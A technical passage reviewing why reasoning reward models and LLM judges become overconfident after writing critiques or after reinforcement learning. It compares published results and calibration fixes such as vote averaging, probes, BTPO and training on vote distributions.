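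Sampling more critiques can't undo the training effect, because training changes which critiques the model writes. Where 70% of them once favoured A, about 99% now do, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that 99%. With 32 critiques, there is a 78% chance that all of them favour A. A pair on which the labels split 90–10 would give a unanimous vote almost every time, so the two pairs would usually get the same vote count.

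The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantage. However, the model learns nothing from groups whose verdicts all agree, and at $q=0.99$ about 92% of groups of eight are like this. So the direction of the drift is clear, but its size in a real reward model has to be measured.

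If the labels record majority votes and the model can tell which response the majority prefers, log loss also pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. The two objectives differ only when the model can't tell what the label will be.

### Other ways of training on critiques

Filtering critiques, as in Mahan and colleagues' STaR-SFT, can also make probabilities more extreme, though less so than reinforcement learning. Suppose a model that favours A 70% of the time writes one critique per pair, on pairs where 70% of the labels are A. Trainers keep only the critiques whose verdict matches the label, which are the $0.7\times 0.7 = 49\%$ that correctly favour A and the $0.3\times 0.3 = 9\%$ that correctly favour B. Of the kept critiques, 84% favour A, so a model that learns to imitate them moves from 70% to 84%. A second round would take it to 93%. The drift disappears if trainers keep sampling until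 every pair has exactly one matching critique, because the kept verdicts then split 70–30 like the labels.

DPO can sharpen the verdicts more than reinforcement learning does. At $p=0.7$, the DPO loss is lowest when the quantity inside the logistic function is 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. That quantity is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the written outputs, so with $\beta=0.1$ the log-odds must rise by 8.5. This raises a starting probability of 0.70 to about 0.9999.

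Hybrid models such as CLoud and Critic-RM should be less affected. Their reward heads are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on answers paired with one critique each, so the loss penalises the overconfidence that a single critique can cause. If the critiques' conclusions are right only 70% of the time on some kind of pair, the head can learn to give scores that imply a 70% probability. Neither study measured whether this happens.

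The table compares the two effects for the example pair, where 70% of people prefer A. It gives expected Brier scores when each critique ends at 0.99 or 0.01.

| Critiques favouring A | Single-critique probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (commitment effect only) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 99% (both effects) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Reinforcement learning makes the averaged probability worse but improves the single-critique score, because the model writes fewer critiques favoring the less popular answer. A researcher who scores one critique per pair would see the Brier score fall after training and might conclude that calibration had improved. Telling the effects apart requires both scores, measured before and after training.

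### Four judges, with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) provide evidence on the commitment effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They prompted four language models from 2024 to act as judges, with no further training: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model specialised in evaluation. The test pairs came from RewardBench and MT-Bench, which has several human votes on each comparison. Each judge either gave its judgement immediately or wrote a brief explanation first. The explanations were generated by greedy decoding, so the probabilities that follow them are single-critique probabilities.

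The judges used three formats. In pointwise scoring, they scored one answer at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, they scored two answers together on the same scale. In pairwise ranking, they only stated which answer was better. The researchers ran both pairwise formats with the answers in each order to offset position bias.

They then compared two ways of turning a judge's distribution over scores into a single score. The mode is the most probable score, and the mean is the average of all scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The modes tie at 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so the mean favours A.

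Writing an explanation first narrowed the distribution in every format. The table shows the average standard deviation on RewardBench, with judgements scaled from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible).

| Judge | Format | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 |
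| Llama-3.1-8B | Pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The same pattern appears on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. These figures come from their March 2025 preprint. In the version published that November, they still conclude that reasoning can collapse the spread and often harms performance.

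A narrower distribution means more confidence, which would be justified if reasoning made the judges more accurate. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used the mean, first with reasoning and then without.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4%, 88.0% | 87.1%, 87.6% | 88.6%, 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7%, 79.3% | 72.1%, 76.8% | 74.2%, 68.6% |
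| Mistral-7B | 63.8%, 72.1% | 68.1%, 71.0% | 63.9%, 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6%, 75.2% | 70.5%, 70.8% | 69.7%, 48.8% |

In both scoring formats, every judge was more accurate overall on RewardBench without reasoning. Splitting the results into RewardBench's four categories and adding MT-Bench gives 40 comparisons, and the judges did better without reasoning in 30 of them. Reasoning hurt mainly the weaker models. In pointwise scoring, GPT-4o did better with reasoning in three of its five comparisons.

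Much of the accuracy lost with written reasoning came from losing information in the score distribution. In pointwise scoring, removing the reasoning raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean score, but by only 1.4 points with the mode. Ties between modes also show that the less probable scores are informative. Without reasoning, Llama's most probable scores for the two answers tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean still picked the right winner on 69% of those. For GPT-4o, the modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those.

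Pairwise ranking was the exception, as reasoning helped all three smaller judges on both benchmarks. Without it, Prometheus-2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. GPT-4o did better with reasoning on MT-Bench but worse on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers directly is harder for a weak judge, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the harm from narrowing the judge's distribution. Most reasoning reward models give a verdict on a pair of answers, so the finding that reasoning lowers accuracy doesn't transfer to them, though the narrowing of the distribution may.

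The published figures also allow a rough calibration check on GPT-4o's rankings. If the judge chooses between two verdicts and gives the less likely one a probability $m$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is never smaller than $m$. After reasoning, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.002, so it gave the less likely verdict an average probability of at most 0.2%. But its most probable verdicts were wrong 11.6% of the time on RewardBench (88.4% accuracy). Without reasoning, the average probability was at most 6.5% and the error rate was 10.3%. By this estimate, GPT-4o was already overconfident without reasoning, and reasoning made it more overconfident.

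Llama's results are less clear. In pairwise ranking, reasoning lowered the upper limit on its predicted error rate from 32% to 22%, but its actual error rate also fell, from 41% to 31%. Llama was overconfident with and without reasoning, but its higher accuracy may justify the added confidence.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy and mean squared error, which is the Brier score when the labels are 0 or 1. On MT-Bench they used the average of the human votes as the label, so a judge does best by predicting how people split. In pointwise scoring without reasoning, using the mean of the judge's scores instead of the mode lowered GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 and Llama's from 0.142 to 0.104. The spread of a judge's scores appears to reflect disagreement between people, so its collapse hurts calibration as well as accuracy.

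### Confidence in question answering

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured calibration directly, though not on preferences. They tested four vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning on four data sets, covering pet breeds, general knowledge, mathematics and expert-level exam questions.

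Two of their confidence measures closely match the two kinds of preference probability. One is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its final answer, after one piece of reasoning. The other is agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. Averaging the ECE over the 16 combinations of model and data set gives:

| Confidence measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
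|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.245 | 0.322 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.337 | 0.236 |

Reasoning worsened the calibration of the token probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations. Calibration error rose most for InternVL3-9B on the exam questions, from 0.168 to 0.468. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among repeated samples in all 16. The commitment effect predicts both results, because uncertainty moves from the final answer into the reasoning, where only repeated sampling can detect it.

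Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in agreement's calibration. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it is right more often, but on the general-knowledge questions, reasoning made all four models less accurate and agreement still became better calibrated. On average, sampling mostly reversed the loss of calibration that reasoning had caused. Agreement with reasoning (0.236) was barely better calibrated than plain token probabilities without reasoning (0.245), which need only one short answer.

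Welch and colleagues call the cause "implicit answer conditioning", and they tested it by editing the reasoning. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, they hid every mention of the model's eventual answer in its reasoning and recalculated the probability of that answer. They then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

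| Condition | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer almost restored the original separation without changing the final answers. This is good evidence that the confidence came from the model having already written its conclusion. However, the test measured ranking rather than calibration, and its results were less clear on mathematics, where hiding random tokens also did substantial damage. In another check, on mathematics, confidence rose at nearly the same rate during the reasoning whether the final answer was right or wrong.

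Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the overconfidence. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right, and it probably arises because models write more about hard questions. Welch and colleagues link this result to a 2025 study by Devic and colleagues, who propose using reasoning length to measure uncertainty in text-only models. They also cite Yoon and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that slow, deliberate reasoning can improve the calibration of a model's self-reported confidence. After reasoning, a model can apparently estimate its own reliability sensibly even while the probability of its answer token stays far too high.

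The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which is trained to reason without being asked, provides weak evidence against a large training effect. If training had made its sampled answers far too unanimous, agreement should have been less well calibrated than in the ordinary version with prompted reasoning. Instead, the ECE of agreement was lower on three of the four data sets, falling from 0.135 to 0.082 on mathematics. The evidence is weak because the Thinking version was also more accurate on all four, which lowers ECE by itself.

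### From answers to preferences

These results apply only partly to reward models. Images may make the problem worse, because a model can reach a firm conclusion by reasoning even when the visual evidence is ambiguous. The exam questions are the closest match to a verdict on a pair, because their answers were nearly always a single token. On those questions, reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities for three of the four models. But neither Welch and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a judge on preference labels with a right-or-wrong reward, so their experiments support the commitment effect but not the training effect, which still rests on the derivation alone.

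Uncertainty about preferences also comes partly from disagreement between people, which reasoning can't reduce. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the calibrated probability is still 70% after the model reasons. On a question with a correct answer, by contrast, a model that reasons well can justifiably move from 70% to 99%.

Agreement across samples may also be less informative for preferences than for mathematics. Ten faulty solutions to a math problem can end in ten different numbers, and that disagreement is a sign of error. A comparison of two answers has only one wrong verdict. If a reward model favors longer answers, ten critiques can give ten different justifications and all choose the longer answer.

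## Can calibrated probabilities be recovered without retraining?

Several methods aim to correct a reward model's probabilities without changing its weights. They sample more critiques, adjust the output using labelled pairs, or read the model's confidence from somewhere other than the final verdict token. How well they work depends on what made the model overconfident. The commitment effect moves uncertainty into the choice of critique, so sampling more critiques can recover it. The training effect makes the critiques themselves too one-sided, so labelled pairs are needed to measure how far the model overstates its confidence.

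### Averaging over critiques

The most direct repair is to sample $K$ critiques of the same pair and average the verdict probabilities. If every probability is near 0 or 1, this is practically the same as counting votes.

The number of generated tokens is proportional to $K$. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a reasoning reward model, generates an average of about 900 tokens per pair on RewardBench. At that length, 8 critiques take about 7,200 tokens and 32 take about 29,000, compared with one token for a model that gives only a verdict.

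If a share $q$ of the critiques the model might write favour A, the vote share among $K$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}.$$

For $q=0.7$, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 8 critiques and 8 points with 32, so eight critiques are too few to reliably distinguish a 70% pair from a 50% pair. The effect on the Brier score is smaller than this suggests. With $K$ critiques, sampling error adds $q(1-q)/K$ to the score, which is 0.21 for one critique, 0.026 for eight and 0.007 for 32, so most of the improvement comes from the first few.

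Small samples can also produce false certainty. At $q=0.7$, eight votes are unanimous about 6% of the time, and a stated probability of 100% has infinite log loss if it is wrong. Adding one imaginary vote to each side avoids this by turning 8–0 into 9–1, or 90%.

Ankner and colleagues averaged CLoud's scores over up to 16 critiques per answer. Accuracy rose only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N selection didn't improve. Among the reasoning problems, only those with solutions of one or two sentences kept benefiting from more critiques. On problems with longer solutions, the smaller model's accuracy declined after eight critiques. The study didn't measure calibration, which could have improved even where accuracy stayed flat.

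CLoud averages rewards, though, and that gives a different answer from averaging probabilities. Suppose one set of critiques puts answer A ahead by 4 and another puts it behind by 2:

$$\sigma\left(\frac{4-2}{2}\right) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{\sigma(4)+\sigma(-2)}{2} \approx \frac{0.98+0.12}{2} = 0.55.$$

Averaging the rewards gives a probability of 0.73 that A is preferred, because the more emphatic critique counts for more. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, because the two critiques' probabilities are already close to 0 or 1 and nearly cancel out. Under log loss, 0.73 is the better prediction if more than about 64% of people prefer A, and 0.55 is better otherwise. Only averaging the probabilities estimates the average over critiques that undoes the commitment effect. CLoud could do this without generating extra text, because 16 critiques of each answer can be combined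 into 256 reward differences.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured how well calibrated vote shares are in practice. They tested two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each in an ordinary version and in the J1 version, which reinforcement learning has trained to judge. Each judge evaluated every pair ten times, and its confidence was the share of votes for the winning verdict. On pairs labelled with human preferences, the ECE was:

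| Judge | Ordinary version | J1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.310 |
| Llama 70B | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.065 | 0.069 |

This rough test of the training effect gave mixed results. The smaller Llama became much worse calibrated with judge training even though its accuracy rose slightly, as the derivation predicts. The larger Llama's calibration improved a little, and Qwen's barely changed.

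Averaging does not always produce calibrated probabilities. The ordinary 70B Llama had no training on verdicts, yet its votes were badly overconfident, as would happen if its critiques shared a bias. Radharapu and colleagues found that taking more than ten samples helped little and tended to increase overconfidence.

### Learning from the pattern of votes

A majority vote discards much of the information in the samples, since 5–4 and 9–0 produce the same winner. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) instead uses the full distribution of votes, including ties. It uses vote counts rather than token probabilities because the verdict token is sharply peaked once the model has written its reasoning, so its exact probability adds little.

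The judge evaluates a pair $n$ times, half of them with the answers swapped, and votes for A, B or a tie. Write $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_0$ for the three counts. The method summarises them in two numbers, one for the lead and one for the frequency of ties:

$$s = \tfrac12\log\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}.$$

The probabilities of the three outcomes are then proportional to

$$\text{A}: e^{\beta s}, \qquad \text{B}: e^{-\beta s}, \qquad \text{tie}: e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}.$$

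Here $\beta$ sets how much a lopsided vote counts, $\eta_0$ sets how common ties are overall, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly tie votes count as evidence of a real tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues fit these three parameters on about 5% of the pairs, usually 50 to 100, by minimising a strictly proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes.

Ignoring ties, the odds of A against B are $\left(\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1}\right)^\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a 5–4 vote gives A a probability of 55% and a 9–0 vote gives it 91%. With $\beta=0.5$, the same votes give 52% and 76%. This is temperature scaling applied to the smoothed vote share, with $T=1/\beta$, so it can pull probabilities toward 50% when reinforcement learning has made the votes too unanimous, but it can't restore lost resolution.

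With 12 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat majority voting on all eight tasks, two in translation and six from RewardBench 2. On Chinese–English translation, it chose the correct outcome from the three options 60.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for majority voting. On factuality, it was correct 56.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for majority voting.

Much of the gain comes from learning how often ties occur. The researchers built the RewardBench 2 ties by pairing two accepted or two rejected answers, and 53.3% of the factuality pairs were ties. The majority vote produced a tie on only about 6% of them. Always answering "tie" would have scored just 3.3 points below the fitted method. On the other seven tasks, the method beat that rule by at least 10 points, so it learns more than how often ties occur.

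The results include accuracy and mean absolute error, which penalizes choosing the wrong winner twice as much as confusing a win with a tie, but not ECE or a Brier score. The formula is fitted with a scoring rule that rewards true probabilities, so its output should be reasonably calibrated on similar pairs if it fits the votes, but this hasn't been tested. The gains levelled off at around 12 samples, which at 900 tokens each would take nearly 11,000 tokens per pair.

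### Reading the probability before the critique

Reading the verdict probability before the model writes anything avoids the commitment effect with less compute. Wang and colleagues got good results from judges this way, using the whole distribution over verdicts and no reasoning. The drawback is losing any accuracy the reasoning would have added.

CAMEL tries to keep both advantages. The model first outputs a verdict token, and the program computes the margin

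$$c(x) = \left|\log P(\text{A}\mid x)-\log P(\text{B}\mid x)\right|.$$

If the margin is at least 5, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a reflection comparing the answers and gives a second verdict, which may overturn the first. The rule needs only access to token probabilities, but CAMEL itself is a trained model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on preference labels, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the final verdict was correct. To stop the model from repeating its first verdict, they trained it on every pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B.

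Always writing the reflection gave 84.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, and never writing it gave 74.8%. The gated version reached 81.9%. On RewardBench, the three figures were 92.8%, 90.5% and 92.4%. (An appendix gives the gated version 84.9% and 94.2% at the same threshold, without explaining the difference, so gaps of two or three points shouldn't carry much weight.)

The appendix also shows how reliable the first verdicts were on either side of the threshold:

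| Benchmark | Pairs above the threshold | Errors above it | Errors below it | Average tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 298 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 505 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 1,114 |

The margin is useful for deciding which pairs need more thought. Zhu and colleagues found the same relationship between margin and accuracy in six other language models. But a margin can rank pairs by difficulty without being calibrated. A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%, so if the margin were calibrated, at most 0.7% of the verdicts above that threshold would be wrong. The error rate was more than four times that on RewardBench and more than thirty times that on JudgeBench. The commitment effect can't be the cause of this overconfidence, because the model had not yet written any reasoning.

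The final probability is harder to interpret. For pairs above the threshold, CAMEL reports $P(v_0\mid x)$, the probability of the first verdict. For the others, it reports $P(v_1\mid x,J)$, the probability of the second verdict $v_1$ after a particular reflection $J$. Because this second probability depends on a single critique, the commitment effect applies in full. Suppose a pair starts at 55% for A, the model writes a reflection that favours A, and the final token gets 99.9%. This pair now looks more certain than one that started at 99.5% and skipped the reflection, although the model was initially much less certain about it. Reinforcement learning on the final verdict may push these probabilities even closer to 0 or 1.

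One remedy would be to sample several reflections for only the uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, CAMEL averages 298 tokens per pair and reflects on about a third of the pairs, so each reflection takes roughly 900 tokens. Ten reflections on each uncertain pair would average about 3,000 tokens per pair across the benchmark, a third of the tokens needed for ten reflections on every pair. The confident pairs would still need a separate correction. Zhu and colleagues report CAMEL's accuracy and error rates, but no calibration score for its final probabilities.

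### Probes on hidden states

Radharapu and colleagues look for the missing uncertainty inside the network. A linear probe is a small model that reads a network's internal representation and predicts something from it. Theirs takes the representation $h$ at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the judge, and outputs

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and $b$ are the only things that training changes. The researchers fitted them on 4,000 labelled pairs, half of them human preferences and half questions with correct answers, by minimising the Brier score.

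The probe predicts whether the judge's verdict is correct. With two possible verdicts, this prediction converts directly into a preference probability. If the probe outputs 0.7, A gets 70% when the judge chose A and 30% when it chose B. The result still depends on the particular critique, but because the probe was trained on real outcomes, it can correct average overconfidence from either the critique or the judge's training.

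The probe needs only one critique to produce a confidence estimate, so it uses about a tenth of the compute of ten votes. The researchers also prompted the judge to express any doubts in its reasoning, so the probe may partly be detecting hedging words.

The table below shows the ECE averaged over the six judges. Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the judge writes after its verdict. The probe was trained on data from the same collection as the first two rows, but not on data from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

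| Test data | Ten votes | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.066 |
| Questions with correct answers | 0.165 | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| JudgeBench | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.129 |

On familiar data, the probe is clearly better calibrated than the vote shares, for both the J1 judges and the ordinary ones. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on 4,000 labels while the vote shares were not adjusted using any. Fitting a temperature to the vote shares on the same labels would have been a fairer test.

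Low ECE also doesn't show that the probe assigns lower confidence to doubtful verdicts. We can check this by measuring how often a correct verdict gets more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On JudgeBench, this was 71.2% for the probe on the ordinary Qwen judge but only 52.4% on the ordinary 8B Llama. The Llama probe improved the average confidence but was hardly better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

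By the same measure, a probe can sometimes do more than temperature scaling. Rescaled token probabilities scored 51.5% on the Qwen judge, so the token probabilities contained almost no information about which verdicts were wrong, and rescaling couldn't add any. The hidden state evidently still held some. The advantage wasn't general, since the J1 version of the same judge scored 63.7% with temperature scaling and 69.1% with the probe. Disagreement among sampled critiques did about as well as the probe on most judges. Radharapu and colleagues report no ECE for temperature scaling, so their results don't show which method gives better-calibrated probabilities.

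Temperature scaling is much easier to apply than a probe. It fits one number instead of thousands of weights, and it needs only the token probabilities. A probe needs access to the judge's internal layers, so it can't be used with models available only through an API, and it may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

### Corrections on new data

The probe probably did poorly on RewardBench because the judges were right about 86% of the time there, compared with about 63% on the human preferences used to fit it. A probe fitted where mistakes are frequent will be underconfident where they are rare. The judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, was closer to their actual accuracy on RewardBench because the benchmark is easy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is preferable where false positives are especially harmful. That is reasonable for deciding when to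 call in a human reviewer, but the probabilities are still miscalibrated.

Temperature scaling would have the same problem. CAMEL's first verdicts above the threshold were right 97.0% of the time on RewardBench and 77.1% on JudgeBench. Lowering the stated probabilities to match those accuracies takes a temperature of at least 1.4 on RewardBench and 4.1 on JudgeBench. With a temperature of 1.4 on both, CAMEL would still assign a probability of at least 97% to JudgeBench verdicts that are wrong almost a quarter of the time.

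The fitted vote model didn't always transfer either when Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted it on one task and tested it on another. Parameters from Chinese–English translation worked well for English–German, but English–German parameters usually made Chinese–English results worse. Transfer within RewardBench 2 was mostly good, except from factuality, but transfer between RewardBench 2 and translation was usually weak. The wording of the instructions also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties on 12.4% of translation pairs with one prompt and 37.6% of the same pairs with another.

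Refitting a method with few parameters at least requires little labelled data. The vote model's error fell sharply as the number of labelled pairs grew from 20 to between 60 and 80, and hardly changed after 100. A developer who can collect that many labels from the new task has little reason to reuse parameters from an old one.

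## Can training keep a reasoning reward model calibrated?

Corrections made after training can lower a reward model's confidence, but they can't restore distinctions between pairs that its probabilities no longer contain. Researchers have tried to preserve these distinctions by changing the training objective. Some keep the Bradley–Terry loss and average it over critiques, some train on the distribution of human votes or ratings, and some reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. The strongest evidence comes from question answering, where rewarding honest confidence greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. The evidence for human preferences is more limited and mostly concerns accuracy.

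### Putting the critique into the Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry loss pushes a scalar reward model's predictions toward true preference rates, but a right-or-wrong reward does not. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to a model that writes critiques. Its method, BTPO, scores one answer at a time. The model writes a critique of the answer, the program adds a question such as "Is this response good?", and the model's probability for the token "Yes" becomes the answer's score.

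A preference label records which answer won, but not the reasoning that led to the choice. BTPO therefore treats the critique as an unobserved variable and averages over everything the model might have written. Let $s(y,c)$ be the probability of "Yes" for answer $y$ after critique $c$. The preference probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}, \qquad p_1 = E_c[s(y_1,c)], \quad p_2 = E_c[s(y_2,c)].$$

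This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log p_1$ and $\log p_2$ as the rewards. If "Yes" has an average probability of 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B, then A has a 70% chance of being preferred. (The averaging happens before the division, so the result can differ slightly from the averaged probability defined earlier, which averages finished preference probabilities.)

Training minimises $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. A common shortcut for unobserved variables is to move the logarithm inside the average and optimise the resulting bound. That fails here because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and the bounds on them point in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead:

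$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{p^-}{p^++p^-}\left(\nabla\log p^+ - \nabla\log p^-\right).$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. A pair that the model already predicts with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, while a pair on which it gives the preferred answer only 30% gets 0.70. (The printed formula for estimating this weight has the preferred answer's scores on top. That contradicts the derivation and is probably a misprint.)

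This weight also makes a moderate probability stable. Suppose 70% of the labels for some kind of pair favour A, and the model gives A a probability $P$. Labels for A push $P$ up with a strength of $0.7(1-P)$, and labels for B push it down with a strength of $0.3P$. The two cancel at $P=0.7$. Without the weight, the strengths would be 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the value of $P$, so training would keep pushing the model towards certainty, much as a right-or-wrong reward does.

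To estimate the gradient, the model writes four critiques of each answer. Each critique's share of the update is its "Yes" probability divided by the sum of the four probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the shares are about 32%, 29%, 32% and 7%. For a preferred answer, training makes the critiques with large shares more likely and raises the probability of "Yes" after them. For a rejected answer, it does the reverse. The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of critiques grows, but with only four it is rough.

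### What BTPO gains in accuracy

Feng and colleagues compared training methods on helpfulness and harmlessness (human preferences collected by Anthropic), instruction following, and mathematics. These are the accuracies for models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Writes a critique | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
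| GRAM | No | 68.7% | 50.2% | 81.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answers judged together | Yes | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answers scored separately | Yes | 59.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| RM-R1 | Yes | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| BTPO | Yes | 70.4% | 60.1% | 87.6% |

(The paper's separate comparison with RM-R1 gives BTPO 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics, without explaining the difference.)

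BTPO beat the plain Bradley–Terry model on all three tests with each of four base models. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.4 to 2.7 on instruction following, and 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. With about 800 to 1,000 test pairs per task, some of the smaller gains could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain wins in all twelve comparisons. So keeping the preference likelihood did not reduce accuracy here.

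BTPO's large lead over right-or-wrong training is less convincing, because part of it may come from a more reliable way of reading the verdict. Feng and colleagues gave none of their own models a preliminary round of supervised training, which other teams often use to teach a model the required format. They also raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%, and say that such scores usually came from formatting errors. These errors can't occur with BTPO, because the program itself supplies the final question and reads the probability. Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though, since RM-R1 did have supervised training, and further training on the new data raised its mathematics score only to 55.9%.

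In one of two further experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the untrained Llama model wrote critiques and a Bradley–Terry model learned to score answers with those critiques attached. This changed accuracy by less than a point compared with having no critiques, whereas BTPO gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Training the model to write useful critiques evidently mattered more than giving it critiques to read.

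The other experiment removed the weight on badly predicted pairs. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 61.4% to 58.5% on instruction following, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. Feng and colleagues explain that without the weight, training focuses too much on pairs that the model already predicts well. The derivation above suggests that calibration should get worse too, but they didn't test this.

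### Which probability does BTPO calibrate?

The BTPO experiments measure only accuracy, and a score of 70.4% doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated. The training loss could plausibly produce good calibration, since the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true preference rate. But the model could still overfit and be overconfident on new pairs, as any Bradley–Terry model could.

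Training also differs from testing because the loss applies to scores averaged over many critiques, while the test uses greedy decoding and a single critique of each answer. As long as the average is right, BTPO does little to make the probability after one critique reliable.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.98 after 70% of its critiques of A and 0.02 after the rest, and the proportions are reversed for B. The average scores are 0.692 and 0.308, so the model gives A a 69% chance, close to the true 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. But if a user samples only one critique of each answer, the preference probability can only be 98%, 50% or 2%. The expected Brier score is then 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even a perfectly trained BTPO model may therefore need several critiques per answer before its probabilities are useful,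 which takes more compute.

GRAM, a pairwise generative reward model from 2025, avoids the problem by giving its verdict without first writing a critique that could commit it to one side. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GRAM slightly outperformed the plain Bradley–Terry model on helpfulness and harmlessness with both Qwen models, and slightly underperformed it with both Llama models. It did worse than Bradley–Terry on mathematics with all four, and scored between 50.0% and 53.3% on instruction following. Feng and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the tasks' need for step-by-step reasoning and to the difficulty of judging both answers in one text. Judging both answers together may be the greater difficulty, because the plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't reason either, yet it scored between 57.0% and 63.4% on the same instruction-following pairs. These comparisons don't show whether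 GRAM is calibrated, either.

### Training on the spread of votes

If several people have judged the same pair, a reward model can learn from the shares of their votes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this with an ordinary language model as the judge. (They are not the team behind STEP-GRM and RightDiff.) For each item, the target $\mathbf{p}$ is the share of annotators who chose each option, and $\mathbf{q}$ is the judge's probability for each option, read from its judgement token. The training loss is

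$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\text{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{q}) + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log q_m\right),$$

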